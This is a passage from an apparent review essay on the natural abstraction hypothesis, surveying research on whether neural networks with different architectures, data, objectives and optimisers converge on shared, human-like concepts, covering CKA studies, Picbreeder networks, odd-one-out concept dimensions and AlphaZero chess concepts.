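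Steering can also succeed when two directions match poorly. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transfers directions for emotions between models that handle both images and text. In pairs involving Ministral-3, the original directions were nearly perpendicular to their counterparts, but maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs were enough to make them work. Directions derived from text and transferred with maps fitted on images had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target model's own directions, yet they still pushed its output towards the right emotion. Successful steering therefore shows that two models have related directions, but it doesn't show that those directions are the same.

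In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether concept directions transfer between models better for reading or for steering. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text to carry directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the study's preset criteria.

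Part of this gap may come from how performance was measured. The measure for probes is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which can't exceed 1. If the target's own probe separates the average true and false statements by three standard deviations and a transferred probe separates them by two, the measure falls from 0.98 to 0.92. The transferred probe then keeps 87% of the above-chance performance despite losing a third of the separation. A steering effect has no ceiling in the same range, so a similar loss could look much larger.

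They also found that the best direction for reading a concept was not the best for changing it, even within one model. A fair comparison of architectures would therefore have to test both. If a probe for *dog* transferred from a transformer to Mamba but the steering direction didn't, the models would share a way to detect dogs but might use that information differently.

### What depends on architecture

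What features represent seems to depend least on architecture. Wang's comparison is the best evidence for this, although it covers small models and many of the features that match most closely are simple. Geometry depends more on architecture, since the LSTM had the same repeating patterns as the transformer but lacked the arrangement that makes the last digit easy to read. Residual connections restored part of that arrangement, and the optimiser also affected it, so knowing only that a model is recurrent or a transformer is not enough to predict its geometry.

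The evidence is mixed on whether architecture affects how networks organise their layers. Matching features in Pythia and Mamba appeared at similar relative depths, but convolutional networks and vision transformers organised their layers quite differently. One would most expect architecture to affect the detailed circuits, because different architectures build them from different components. Mamba's induction circuit fits that expectation, since it uses the same overall method as a transformer's but different steps.

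None of these comparisons tests the prediction that a fixed-size state will push a network towards keeping natural latents and discarding other detail. Wang's autoencoders read the activations at the current token, where both models have 768 values, so they couldn't show such an effect. A better test would give both models a long story about a dog, then use probes on Mamba's state and on the activations the transformer keeps for earlier tokens to see what each model still stores about the opening. The prediction implies that Mamba would lose the opening's exact words sooner than the fact that the story is about a dog.

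## How much do the data, the objective and the learning algorithm matter?

Networks with the same architecture can differ in their training photographs, objectives or optimisers. If the structure of the world determines which abstractions a network learns, these differences should have little effect, as long as the training data cover enough of the same world.

### Sharing training data

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks and varied how much training data the two shared. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and learned the same categories from the same number of examples. The overlap ranged from 0, where the two networks saw entirely different photographs of dogs, for example, to 1, where they saw the same ones. The researchers did this with small convolutional networks and, using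 blocks of text instead of photographs, with small GPT-style language models.

CKA generally rose with overlap, even on kinds of images that neither network had trained on. The CKA scores are raw, but the networks had the same width at every level of overlap, so width can't explain the trend.

The trend isn't necessarily a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Even with no photographs in common, both networks were trained on photographs of dogs from the same collection. If sharing the exact photographs makes the networks more alike, each must have learned something about its own photographs as well as about dogs in general, which is to be expected with small training sets. The hypothesis implies that the effect should shrink as both sets grow, but Li and colleagues kept the size of the sets constant.

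### Same images, different labels

Li's group also varied how many categories the two networks shared. This usually had a similar effect, but on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small photographs, networks that shared fewer categories were more alike when tested on the same kind of photographs. The group attributes this to the features being more spread out when the networks shared more categories. That explanation is doubtful because CKA ignores overall scale.

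Networks that share more categories also share more photographs, so the group built a set of 800,000 images to separate the two effects. Each image shows one of eight shapes and one of ten digits, in one of ten colours. Both networks in a pair trained on the same images, and only the labels changed. In pairs with no overlap in labels, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In pairs with partial overlap, each learned two properties, one of which they shared. In pairs with full overlap, both learned all three. CKA rose with the overlap in labels, so the objective affects a network's representation even when the images are identical.

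However, the number of categories also rose, from about ten to 800. Finer labels alone could make two networks more alike, since a network that has to name all three properties can't discard any of them. One could test this by training two networks to name only the shape, so that they share their whole task but have only eight categories.

To compare the influences, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the amount of overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared labels on identical images, and 0.747 when shared categories changed both. Mutual information measures how reliably CKA changes with overlap, not by how much, so these figures don't show which influence changes CKA most. It also doesn't distinguish rises from falls, so the reversed trends on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet could contribute to the highest figure. In addition, the three figures come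 from different mixes of models and datasets.

### Objectives in existing image networks

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 existing image networks on 23 sets of images. The networks had three kinds of objective. Supervised networks learn to predict the labels people have given to photographs, image-text networks learn to match photographs with captions, and self-supervised networks learn from photographs alone, for example by filling in hidden patches.

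The researchers mainly wanted to know whether similarity on one set of images predicts similarity on another. If two networks are more alike than most on photographs of flowers, are they also more alike than most on microscope slides of tissue? The researchers computed CKA for every pair of networks on each set, then correlated the scores from every two sets. The average correlation was 0.76, so similarity on one set usually predicted similarity on another, but how well it did so depended on the objective. The pattern of similarities was most consistent among self-supervised networks and least consistent between supervised and image-text networks. Whether a network was convolutional or a transformer made little difference.

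Two networks can be consistently unlike each other, so consistency is different from similarity. Image-text networks had the most similar representations, whatever their architecture, while self-supervised networks were less similar to each other but more consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that learning categories or captions ties a network's features to those concepts, which may not suit other images. They also mention a less interesting possibility, that the layers they took from self-supervised networks may be further from the training task than those they took from the others.

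The study also qualifies Huh's claim that more capable networks are more alike. Accurate networks had similar representations on datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, but many pairs of accurate networks had quite different ones on ImageNet. Ciernik's group suggests that there are more ways to classify varied photographs accurately. Grass in the background, for example, helps to distinguish a dog from a truck but hardly helps to tell one flower from another.

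### Training on many tasks

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) had earlier shown in a controlled setting how the number of tasks affects what a network represents. Johnston and Fusi started with five independent variables, which could stand for things like the size of a dog and the brightness of the light. They scrambled these variables into a high-dimensional input in which only about 4% of the units were active at a time. A network then learned to answer yes-or-no questions from this input. Each answer depended on which side of a randomly chosen flat boundary the five variables lay.

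Johnston and Fusi call a representation abstract if what one learns about a variable in one situation carries over to another. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on the network's last hidden layer using half of the possible situations, then tested it on the other half. For example, a classifier trained to tell large dogs from small ones in bright light would be tested in dim light. In a stricter version, they predicted a variable's exact value. The scrambled input did badly on both tests. When the network was trained on a single task, the hidden layer's representation collapsed onto roughly one line. It became fully abstract once the network was trained on at least as many tasks as there were variables.

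A little algebra suggests why that number matters. Let z be the five variables and h the hidden layer. Suppose the answer to question p depends on the sign of wₚ·z, and the network computes it from vₚ·h. If vₚ·h = wₚ·z for five different questions, stacking the equations gives

V h = W z, and so z = W⁻¹V h

Each variable is then a linear function of the hidden layer. With only four questions, W has no inverse. The labels fix only the sign of each answer, so training doesn't have to make the two sides equal, but in these experiments the network came close enough to pass the tests.

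The tasks helped the network considerably, because every boundary was flat in the five variables the researchers hoped to recover. Johnston and Fusi report that the result also holds when most of the tasks aren't closely related to those variables. But neither their tests nor Roeder's theorem establishes which inputs lie close together.

### Predicting what happens next

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as where a block will end up when a robot pushes it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environment makes such models converge. Each model had a frozen image network, which turned video frames into features, and a six-layer transformer, which learned to predict the next frame's features. All the models used the same transformer design, but their image networks included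 SigLIP, MAE, four sizes of DINOv2 and a small convolutional network, ResNet-18.

In five simulated environments, the researchers compared each transformer with the fully trained one that used the smallest DINOv2. The mutual nearest-neighbour score was high from the start for transformers that used the other sizes of DINOv2. It started lower for those that used SigLIP or MAE and rose in most environments over ten passes through the data, while it stayed low for those that used ResNet.

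The image networks were already somewhat alike, so the transformers might have got their similarity from them. But the similarity scores were usually lower for the transformers after one pass of training than for the image networks, and often rose again by the tenth pass. Over the same period, the transformers didn't generally become more like their own image networks. This is reasonable evidence that learning to predict made the transformers more alike, although a rise above the image networks' scores would be stronger evidence than a recovery from a dip. At later stages of training, up to about 50 passes, the models stayed in broadly the same order, but the scores didn't keep rising.

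Li, Ma and colleagues attribute ResNet's isolation to architecture. But the ResNet model was also much worse at planning, succeeding in 26% of block-pushing trials compared with 90% for the reference model, so it may have learned less about the environment. The models' objectives also differed slightly, because each transformer had to predict the features of its own image network. Networks didn't group by architecture in Ciernik's comparison, which is another reason to doubt that convolution alone explains ResNet's isolation.

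### Two ways to draw a skull

The networks discussed so far were all trained by gradient descent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with an evolutionary search guided by people's choices. The search took place on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then made new pictures by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue, and one such line of pictures led to a picture of a skull.

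Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to draw the same picture. The two skulls look identical. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, one can draw any neuron's activation across the whole picture and see exactly what it contributes.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides match only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. Networks for a butterfly and an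 apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swings only the stem, whereas changes in the trained network tend to affect several parts at once.

Kumar's group calls the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several separate places, and entangled, because it mixes things that should be independent. A much simpler function shows what fracture means. Two networks can both compute the absolute value of x:

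k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1

The two networks give the same output for every input. Changing k in the first network changes the steepness of both arms of the V-shaped graph equally, so the graph stays symmetric, but changing a in the second affects only the right arm. The second network is symmetric only because two of its parameters happen to be equal, whereas the symmetry is built into the first.

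In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) used the same function to show how this affects further learning. They repeatedly retrained networks on a steeper V and then on the original one, using only the right half of the graph. Networks built by hand to share the slope preserved the left half much better than networks trained from scratch. The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained copies that drew the same pictures. The advantage disappeared when the new slope was too different from the old one, because large updates broke the shared structure.

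### Does the skull show that the algorithm matters?

The comparison shows that two networks can produce identical images even though only one has an internal variable for the mouth. Their internal representations clearly failed to converge, but the cause is harder to identify.

A rotation of the neurons could hide tidy structure in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, but this helped only slightly. They also changed weights along random directions, and again the evolved skull changed in orderly ways while the trained one became distorted. Networks with ordinary ReLU neurons had the same problem. These checks make it unlikely that a simple rotation explains the trained network's apparent disorder, though they don't cover every change of description.

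The human guidance is a more serious difficulty. Picbreeder made new pictures by changing weights, and people kept the ones they found interesting. They probably therefore favoured networks in which changing a weight does something meaningful, which is almost exactly what the weight test measures. The trained network was rewarded only for matching the picture, not for having a separate control for the mouth. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution had to reproduce Picbreeder images without human choices, and the resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the objective matters at least as much as the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

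The architectures weren't entirely equal either. Gradient descent failed to draw the skull with the evolved sparse wiring, and succeeded only after the conversion to fully connected layers. The evolved network uses only part of that larger architecture, while the trained one can use all of it. Training also used all 65,536 pixels at every step, so it lacked the noise from small batches that can favour some solutions over others. Each picture has only one evolved network, so we can't tell whether a second network evolved to draw the skull would have the same controls.

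These results may not hold at larger scale, because the networks are tiny and each learns only one picture. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls, some with open mouths, would benefit much more from representing the mouth separately. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility, but worry that the problem would persist wherever data are scarce. They also report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-3's inconsistency could come from separate mechanisms for counting objects and animals, or from one mechanism that sometimes receives the wrong input. Training on ordinary text can also lead to a shared solution, since Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for ordinary sums, months and weekdays.

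A further experiment suggests that gradient descent itself isn't the obstacle. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for having activations that were easy to compress. The first network, still trained by gradient descent, learned to draw the butterfly using visibly more regular patterns. That judgement comes from looking at the neurons, and two of the researchers had also proposed the original hypothesis. On division modulo 97, not counting the training of the second network, the fastest version of the method reached the general solution in about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone, but faster learning doesn't show that the final solution is different.

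### Optimisers

Less drastic changes to the algorithm also affect what networks learn. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers usually judge optimisers by speed and neglect the kind of solution each one reaches. They propose choosing an optimiser for the kinds of solution it favours, as researchers already do with architectures.

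The optimiser Muon illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the gradient of a weight matrix contains two patterns, one ten times as strong as the other. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights ten times as much for the stronger pattern, while Muon makes the two changes about equal. A network trained with gradient descent therefore tends to learn strong patterns first, while one trained with Muon learns weak ones alongside them.

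*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes networks trained on the same images, which contained two clues to the label, a digit and a telltale pixel. On test images where the clues disagreed, the network trained by stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The test only measures which clue determined the answer, so both networks may still have represented both clues. But the difference matters to someone who wants a network to use the concept *digit*.

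*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also finds systematic differences between optimisers with matched architectures and training budgets, but these favour Muon, so we can't conclude that Muon generally learns worse features. Whether learning weak patterns early helps presumably depends on whether those patterns are real properties of the world or accidents of the training set.

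### Comparing the influences

Few studies vary more than one of these factors and measure the results on the same scale, and the best available is Fu's work on numbers. Swapping numbers between texts lowered the transformer's last-digit score about four times as much as changing its optimiser did, and changing the optimiser mattered slightly more than choosing among the three successful architectures. The data mattered most of these three, but swapping the numbers removed much of what there was to learn, whereas both optimisers are reasonable choices. The plain LSTM's failure also shows that using a less suitable architecture can matter more than any of these changes.

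For image networks, Ciernik's results suggest that the objective matters more than architecture or size. The effect of the objective is much harder to separate from that of the data. In that study, all the networks trained on the largest collections were image-text networks, and all those trained on the larger version of ImageNet were supervised. The networks trained on the standard version had various objectives and didn't show the same low consistency, which points towards the objective. But none of the image-text networks had trained on ImageNet, so no statistical correction can show how one would have turned out if it had.

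Architecture and data can be just as hard to separate, even in an experiment designed to separate them. A tokeniser converts text into a language model's input, so changing the tokeniser changes the input even if the documents stay the same. In Fu's addition experiments, for example, the last digit became easy to read because the tokeniser split long numbers into groups of three digits. The tokeniser could be counted as part of the architecture or part of the data, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either description.

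## Are the shared abstractions the ones people use?

Separately trained networks could converge on concepts that no person has. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) imagines a network that separates photographs of sweaters from those of shoes. The network could use overall shape or cues such as laces and pleats, as people do, or it could use a texture that sweaters reliably have but that people don't rely on.

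Networks do learn useful features that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose work Freiesleben discusses, processed a set of images so that the useful clues to each label were patterns of this kind. Networks trained on these images still did well on ordinary ones, including networks with other architectures. So some real, useful features are available to several architectures but unfamiliar to people, which in terms of Wentworth's original claims is convergence without human-compatibility.

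### The odd one out

To compare people's concepts with a network's, researchers need a task that both can do. One such task is picking the odd one out of three objects. Given a tomato, some milk and a table, you'd probably pick the table, because the others are food. If wine replaces the table, you might pick the tomato. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) uses this example to explain why each object should appear in many different trios. The resulting collection, THINGS, contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

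To get from these answers to concepts, researchers give each object a list of numbers for how strongly it has each of several properties. None of the numbers can be negative. The similarity of two objects, s, is the dot product of their lists. The chance that people will pair objects i and j and leave out k is then

p = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Suppose the only properties are "food" and "drink", and that the tomato scores (2, 0), milk and wine both score (2, 2), and the table scores (0, 0). The formula gives a 96% chance of leaving out the table in the first trio, and the same chance of leaving out the tomato in the second. In practice, an algorithm adjusts the scores to predict the real answers as well as possible while keeping most scores near zero. People then name each property by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

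In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the task to language models, some of which also accept images. They collected 4.7 million answers about the same 1,854 objects and found 66 dimensions, which people could interpret and which grouped objects much as people do. The dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models that accept images came closer to people's choices.

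The match is striking, but one task may not reveal a stable set of concepts. People's answers imply much the same similarities between things whether they list features, rate pairs or choose the odd one out. GPT-3's answers didn't agree across tasks in this way, according to *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023). GPT-3 is several generations old, so someone should repeat the test on current models before anyone relies on either result.

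Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, made a closer comparison between people and VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They simulated 20 million choices by having the network pick the two photographs whose activations in a late layer had the largest dot product. The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human and network patterns of similarity had a correlation of 0.55. A few dimensions had correlations as high as 0.80, and the correlations for the rest were progressively lower.

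Raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people judged most of the human ones to be about meaning, such as being food. The network had many more dimensions that were about appearance, such as being round or green, or that mixed meaning and appearance. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions as well as photographs.

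Dimensions that looked alike could also differ in what they covered. The human and network sets each had a dimension that seemed to be about animals. The human dimension was high for animals in general, but the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh. Presumably cages and animals often appear in the same photographs, so a network can classify well without separating them. The fifth test is meant to catch this kind of failure, since a concept of dogs should apply to hairless dogs as well as spaniels.

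Some of this gap may come from the task. A person choosing between three objects can think about what each is for, while the network's choice comes directly from one layer. Mahner's group acknowledges that people may also rely heavily on appearance when they first recognise an object.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, studied what brings the similarities a network finds between objects closer to those people see. Size and architecture had almost no effect, while training data and the objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well but did badly on royal and sports-related objects. That seems reasonable, since a crown and a throne look nothing alike and are related only by how people use them. A linear map fitted to human judgements from one dataset also improved the match on two others. So the networks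 had much of the right information but weighted it differently from people, as in Bangachev's model of networks that share attributes.

### Shared dimensions and the brain

If the properties networks agree on were mostly artefacts of how people build networks, we wouldn't expect them to match brains especially well. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this on more than 200,000 dimensions from image networks, each a principal component of one layer's activations.

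Chen and Bonner gave each dimension two scores. The first, universality, measures how well the activations of other networks predict the dimension. The second measures how well activity in a person's visual cortex predicts it, using fMRI recordings of eight people who looked at the same 872 photographs. They correlated the two scores in four groups of networks.

| What differed between the networks | Number of networks | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for rank |
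|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Seed, without training | 20 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column matters because a dimension with a lot of variance is easier to predict from any network or brain. Chen and Bonner therefore controlled for each dimension's rank by variance, which cut the correlations a good deal but didn't remove them.

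The untrained networks have the highest correlation, but this does not refute the claim that learning is responsible, because a correlation only shows that the two scores rise together. Even the most universal dimensions of untrained networks matched the brain weakly, while those of trained networks matched it much better. In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions also grouped photographs by subject, such as food, sports or animals. Similarities between photographs computed from these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities computed from captions, compared with 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks and zero for the least universal dimensions of trained ones.

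Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each trained network, the network's overall similarity to the visual cortex rose slightly. The shared part of these networks therefore accounts for nearly all the similarity researchers usually measure. But predicting a dimension from brain activity shows only that the information is present in the visual cortex, and a person may have no concept that corresponds to it.

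Mahner and colleagues found a similar pattern in their later study of 162 image networks, using recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Networks whose dimensions recurred more often in other networks also predicted the monkeys' neural activity better, with a correlation of 0.74.

The same study used each network's dimensions to predict human odd-one-out choices. The half that recurred most got 42% right and the other half got 37%, where guessing would get 33%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from disagreements between people that no model could get more than about 68%. The half that recurred most covers about a quarter of the distance from guessing to that ceiling, and the other half about a tenth. Fitting the dimensions to people's answers, which Mahner's group didn't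 do, would probably have raised both scores. The dimensions that recurred most are clearly better at predicting people's choices, but they still leave most of those choices unexplained.

Human raters described 80% of the most recurrent dimensions as at least partly about meaning. The 2024 study found that networks favour appearance, but it counted all of a network's dimensions together, while the later study sorted them by how often they recur. The two results are consistent if networks share a core of fairly human concepts and each adds many dimensions of its own.

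Eight of nine networks given extra training on human similarity judgements ended up with more universal dimensions, so training them to be more human also made them more like other networks. If human concepts were one arbitrary set among many, one would expect this training to make a network less like the others.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

People already know what a dog is, so comparisons like these can't tell us much about concepts that people lack. AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player by playing only against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond what people know about chess. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters got better at solving such positions.

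Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so a new concept can become human as soon as someone learns to do both. AlphaZero's concepts count against the claim that networks converge on concepts people already have, but they are compatible with a weaker claim, that people can learn the concepts networks converge on. Wentworth takes fast learning from a few examples as a sign that a concept is natural, and the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples.

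The weaker claim would still be useful for alignment, but someone would have to find each concept, work out examples and teach it to the people checking the system before they could tell whether the system was using it properly. Top grandmasters are also about the best students available, so other people may find such concepts harder to learn.

The chess result is limited evidence because it comes from only four players, and a player can solve more positions with only a rough version of AlphaZero's concept, just as VGG-16 classified photographs well with a rough version of *animal*. The result also covers only concepts that Schut's method could extract, so AlphaZero may have others that nobody could learn. Finally, these concepts came from one system, and before calling them natural, we'd want to know that a chess program with a different architecture learns them too.

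### Do concepts depend on senses and needs?

Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis think that it overstates the world's role, and that when two learners share a concept, this is almost entirely because the learners are alike. For example, if two robots explore the same house, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera, the first may develop the concept *blue* and the second won't. Presumably, one could prevent a learner from developing any concept by removing the sense it depends on.

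Goals can have the same effect. Suppose two agents can see and flip every pixel on a six-by-six board, where each pixel starts out black or white at random. Agent A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Agent B scores points for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white ones around the rim. If each has to use a short program, A will probably develop the concept *top half* and B the concept *centre*. Neither concept helps with the other agent's goal. The central square takes up 8 of the 18 pixels in each half, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether B wants it black.

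The critics conclude that two learners will share concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. With that many conditions, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical learners have identical concepts.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the world offers a fixed set of good concepts, and that a learner's senses and goals determine which ones it uses. A narrow agent may need only a few. An agent that can pursue many different goals will need nearly all of them, because otherwise it would have to model the world in so much detail that it would need an enormous amount of data or computation. The hypothesis rules out a continuum of slightly different concepts.

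The theory of natural latents gives a further reply to the pixel game. The pixels start out independent, and independent variables have only a trivial natural latent, so this world contains nothing to abstract and any concepts have to come from the goals. But for anyone who has to deal with other agents, those agents' goals are part of the world. If a third agent studies finished boards without knowing who played, any pixel along the top edge reveals the player, because it is black if A played and white if B did. Once you know the player, you know every pixel. The player's identity is therefore a natural latent between any two groups of pixels that each include one from the top edge. To predict A's boards compactly, the observer would also need the concept *top half*, although it gets no points for it.

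This reply works better for concepts about other agents' behaviour than for concepts that summarise a learner's own concerns. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how people and language models trade brevity against meaning, gives the example of someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground and may remember only "big scary dog near kids". The word "scary" wasn't in the original sentence. The summary suits someone who worries about children, but a learner that only had to reconstruct the sentence would have more use for the breed. Similarly, a machine might share our concept of an electron but have nothing like our concept of *easy*, because what is easy depends on who is doing it.

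Defenders of natural abstractions point to people who are both deaf and blind. Some have learned to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and Helen Keller learned to speak. So people can acquire much the same concepts through very different senses. But Keller and the others learned from people who could see and hear, so these cases don't show which concepts someone would develop alone.

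Language models are an extreme case of learning second-hand. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models. The models' ratings were close to people's on features that have little to do with the body, further off on sensory features, and furthest off on features that involve movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features and even on touch. Those models differed from the others in other ways too, so training on images may not fully explain the improvement. The results still support a compromise in which the senses affect some parts of a concept much more than others.

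A weakness of the menu reply is that if a missing concept only means the learner didn't need it, missing concepts can never refute the hypothesis. Two capable learners whose concepts overlap but don't match would be better evidence against it. VGG-16's mixture of animals and cages is an example, but VGG-16 is old and not very capable. The evidence would be stronger if the most capable current networks still had many such mixtures.

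Freiesleben himself thinks networks learn both human and non-human concepts. As evidence for the human ones, he cites experiments in which moving a network's activations along the direction for a concept changed its output. For example, adding or removing red affected whether a network classified an image as a fire engine. But the images that define a concept can be ambiguous. If the only orange things in the collection are basketballs, the direction labelled "basketball" may stand for orange. The method also can't find non-human concepts, because people have to supply the examples. Freiesleben suspects that there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. If he's right, a method that searches only for human concepts will make networks' concepts seem more like people's than they are.

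### What networks inherit from people

In nearly all this evidence, the models may have copied human categories instead of discovering them in the structure of the world. Human writing is full of these categories, so a language model trained on it could sort tomatoes and milk as people do just by copying. Fu's work on numbers shows that such copying happens, since the networks learned the properties that decimal notation makes visible and missed others. The results from Du's and Xu's groups are the most exposed to this problem because all their models learned from text.

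Image classifiers learn human categories from their labels. Mahner's group compared networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Those trained to name objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from pictures had the least universal. We'd expect this if labels led networks to learn a common set of human categories. But captions had no clear effect of this kind when the group compared nine networks trained on one collection of photographs. The dimensions were less universal in networks trained only to match photographs with captions than in those trained on the photographs alone or with both methods, though with so few networks this could be chance.

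Part of this problem doesn't apply to Chen and Bonner's group of nine networks, because most of them learned without labels, from tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or working out how far a picture had been rotated. Their shared dimensions still matched the brain. But people decide what is worth photographing and usually put it in the middle of the frame, so a network can learn our idea of what counts as an object even without labels. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner also found brain-like shared dimensions among networks trained on very different image collections, such as faces and places, but people had chosen those images too.

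The macaque recordings help because monkeys don't read labels or captions, so language can't explain why their brains respond as they do, though it could still explain why the networks do. Monkeys also have eyes and ancestors much like ours, so their agreement with people is only weak evidence of how a very different kind of learner would see the world.

AlphaZero and the small networks that learned clock addition were trained without human text or human labels, although people invented chess and chose the sums. In both cases, researchers found concepts or methods that were new to people or at least unusual. People don't add hours by combining cosines from several circles, but mathematicians easily understood the method once they saw it. Schut's group was looking for unfamiliar concepts, so its results don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts are unfamiliar. Still, the best evidence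 of human-like concepts comes from the networks with the most human data, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis.

A cleaner test would train networks on video that nobody had framed or selected, such as footage from cameras attached to wandering robots or wild animals. Researchers could then find the dimensions that recur across architectures and test them on cases where appearance suggests a different answer from the human concept, such as an empty cage or a hairless dog.
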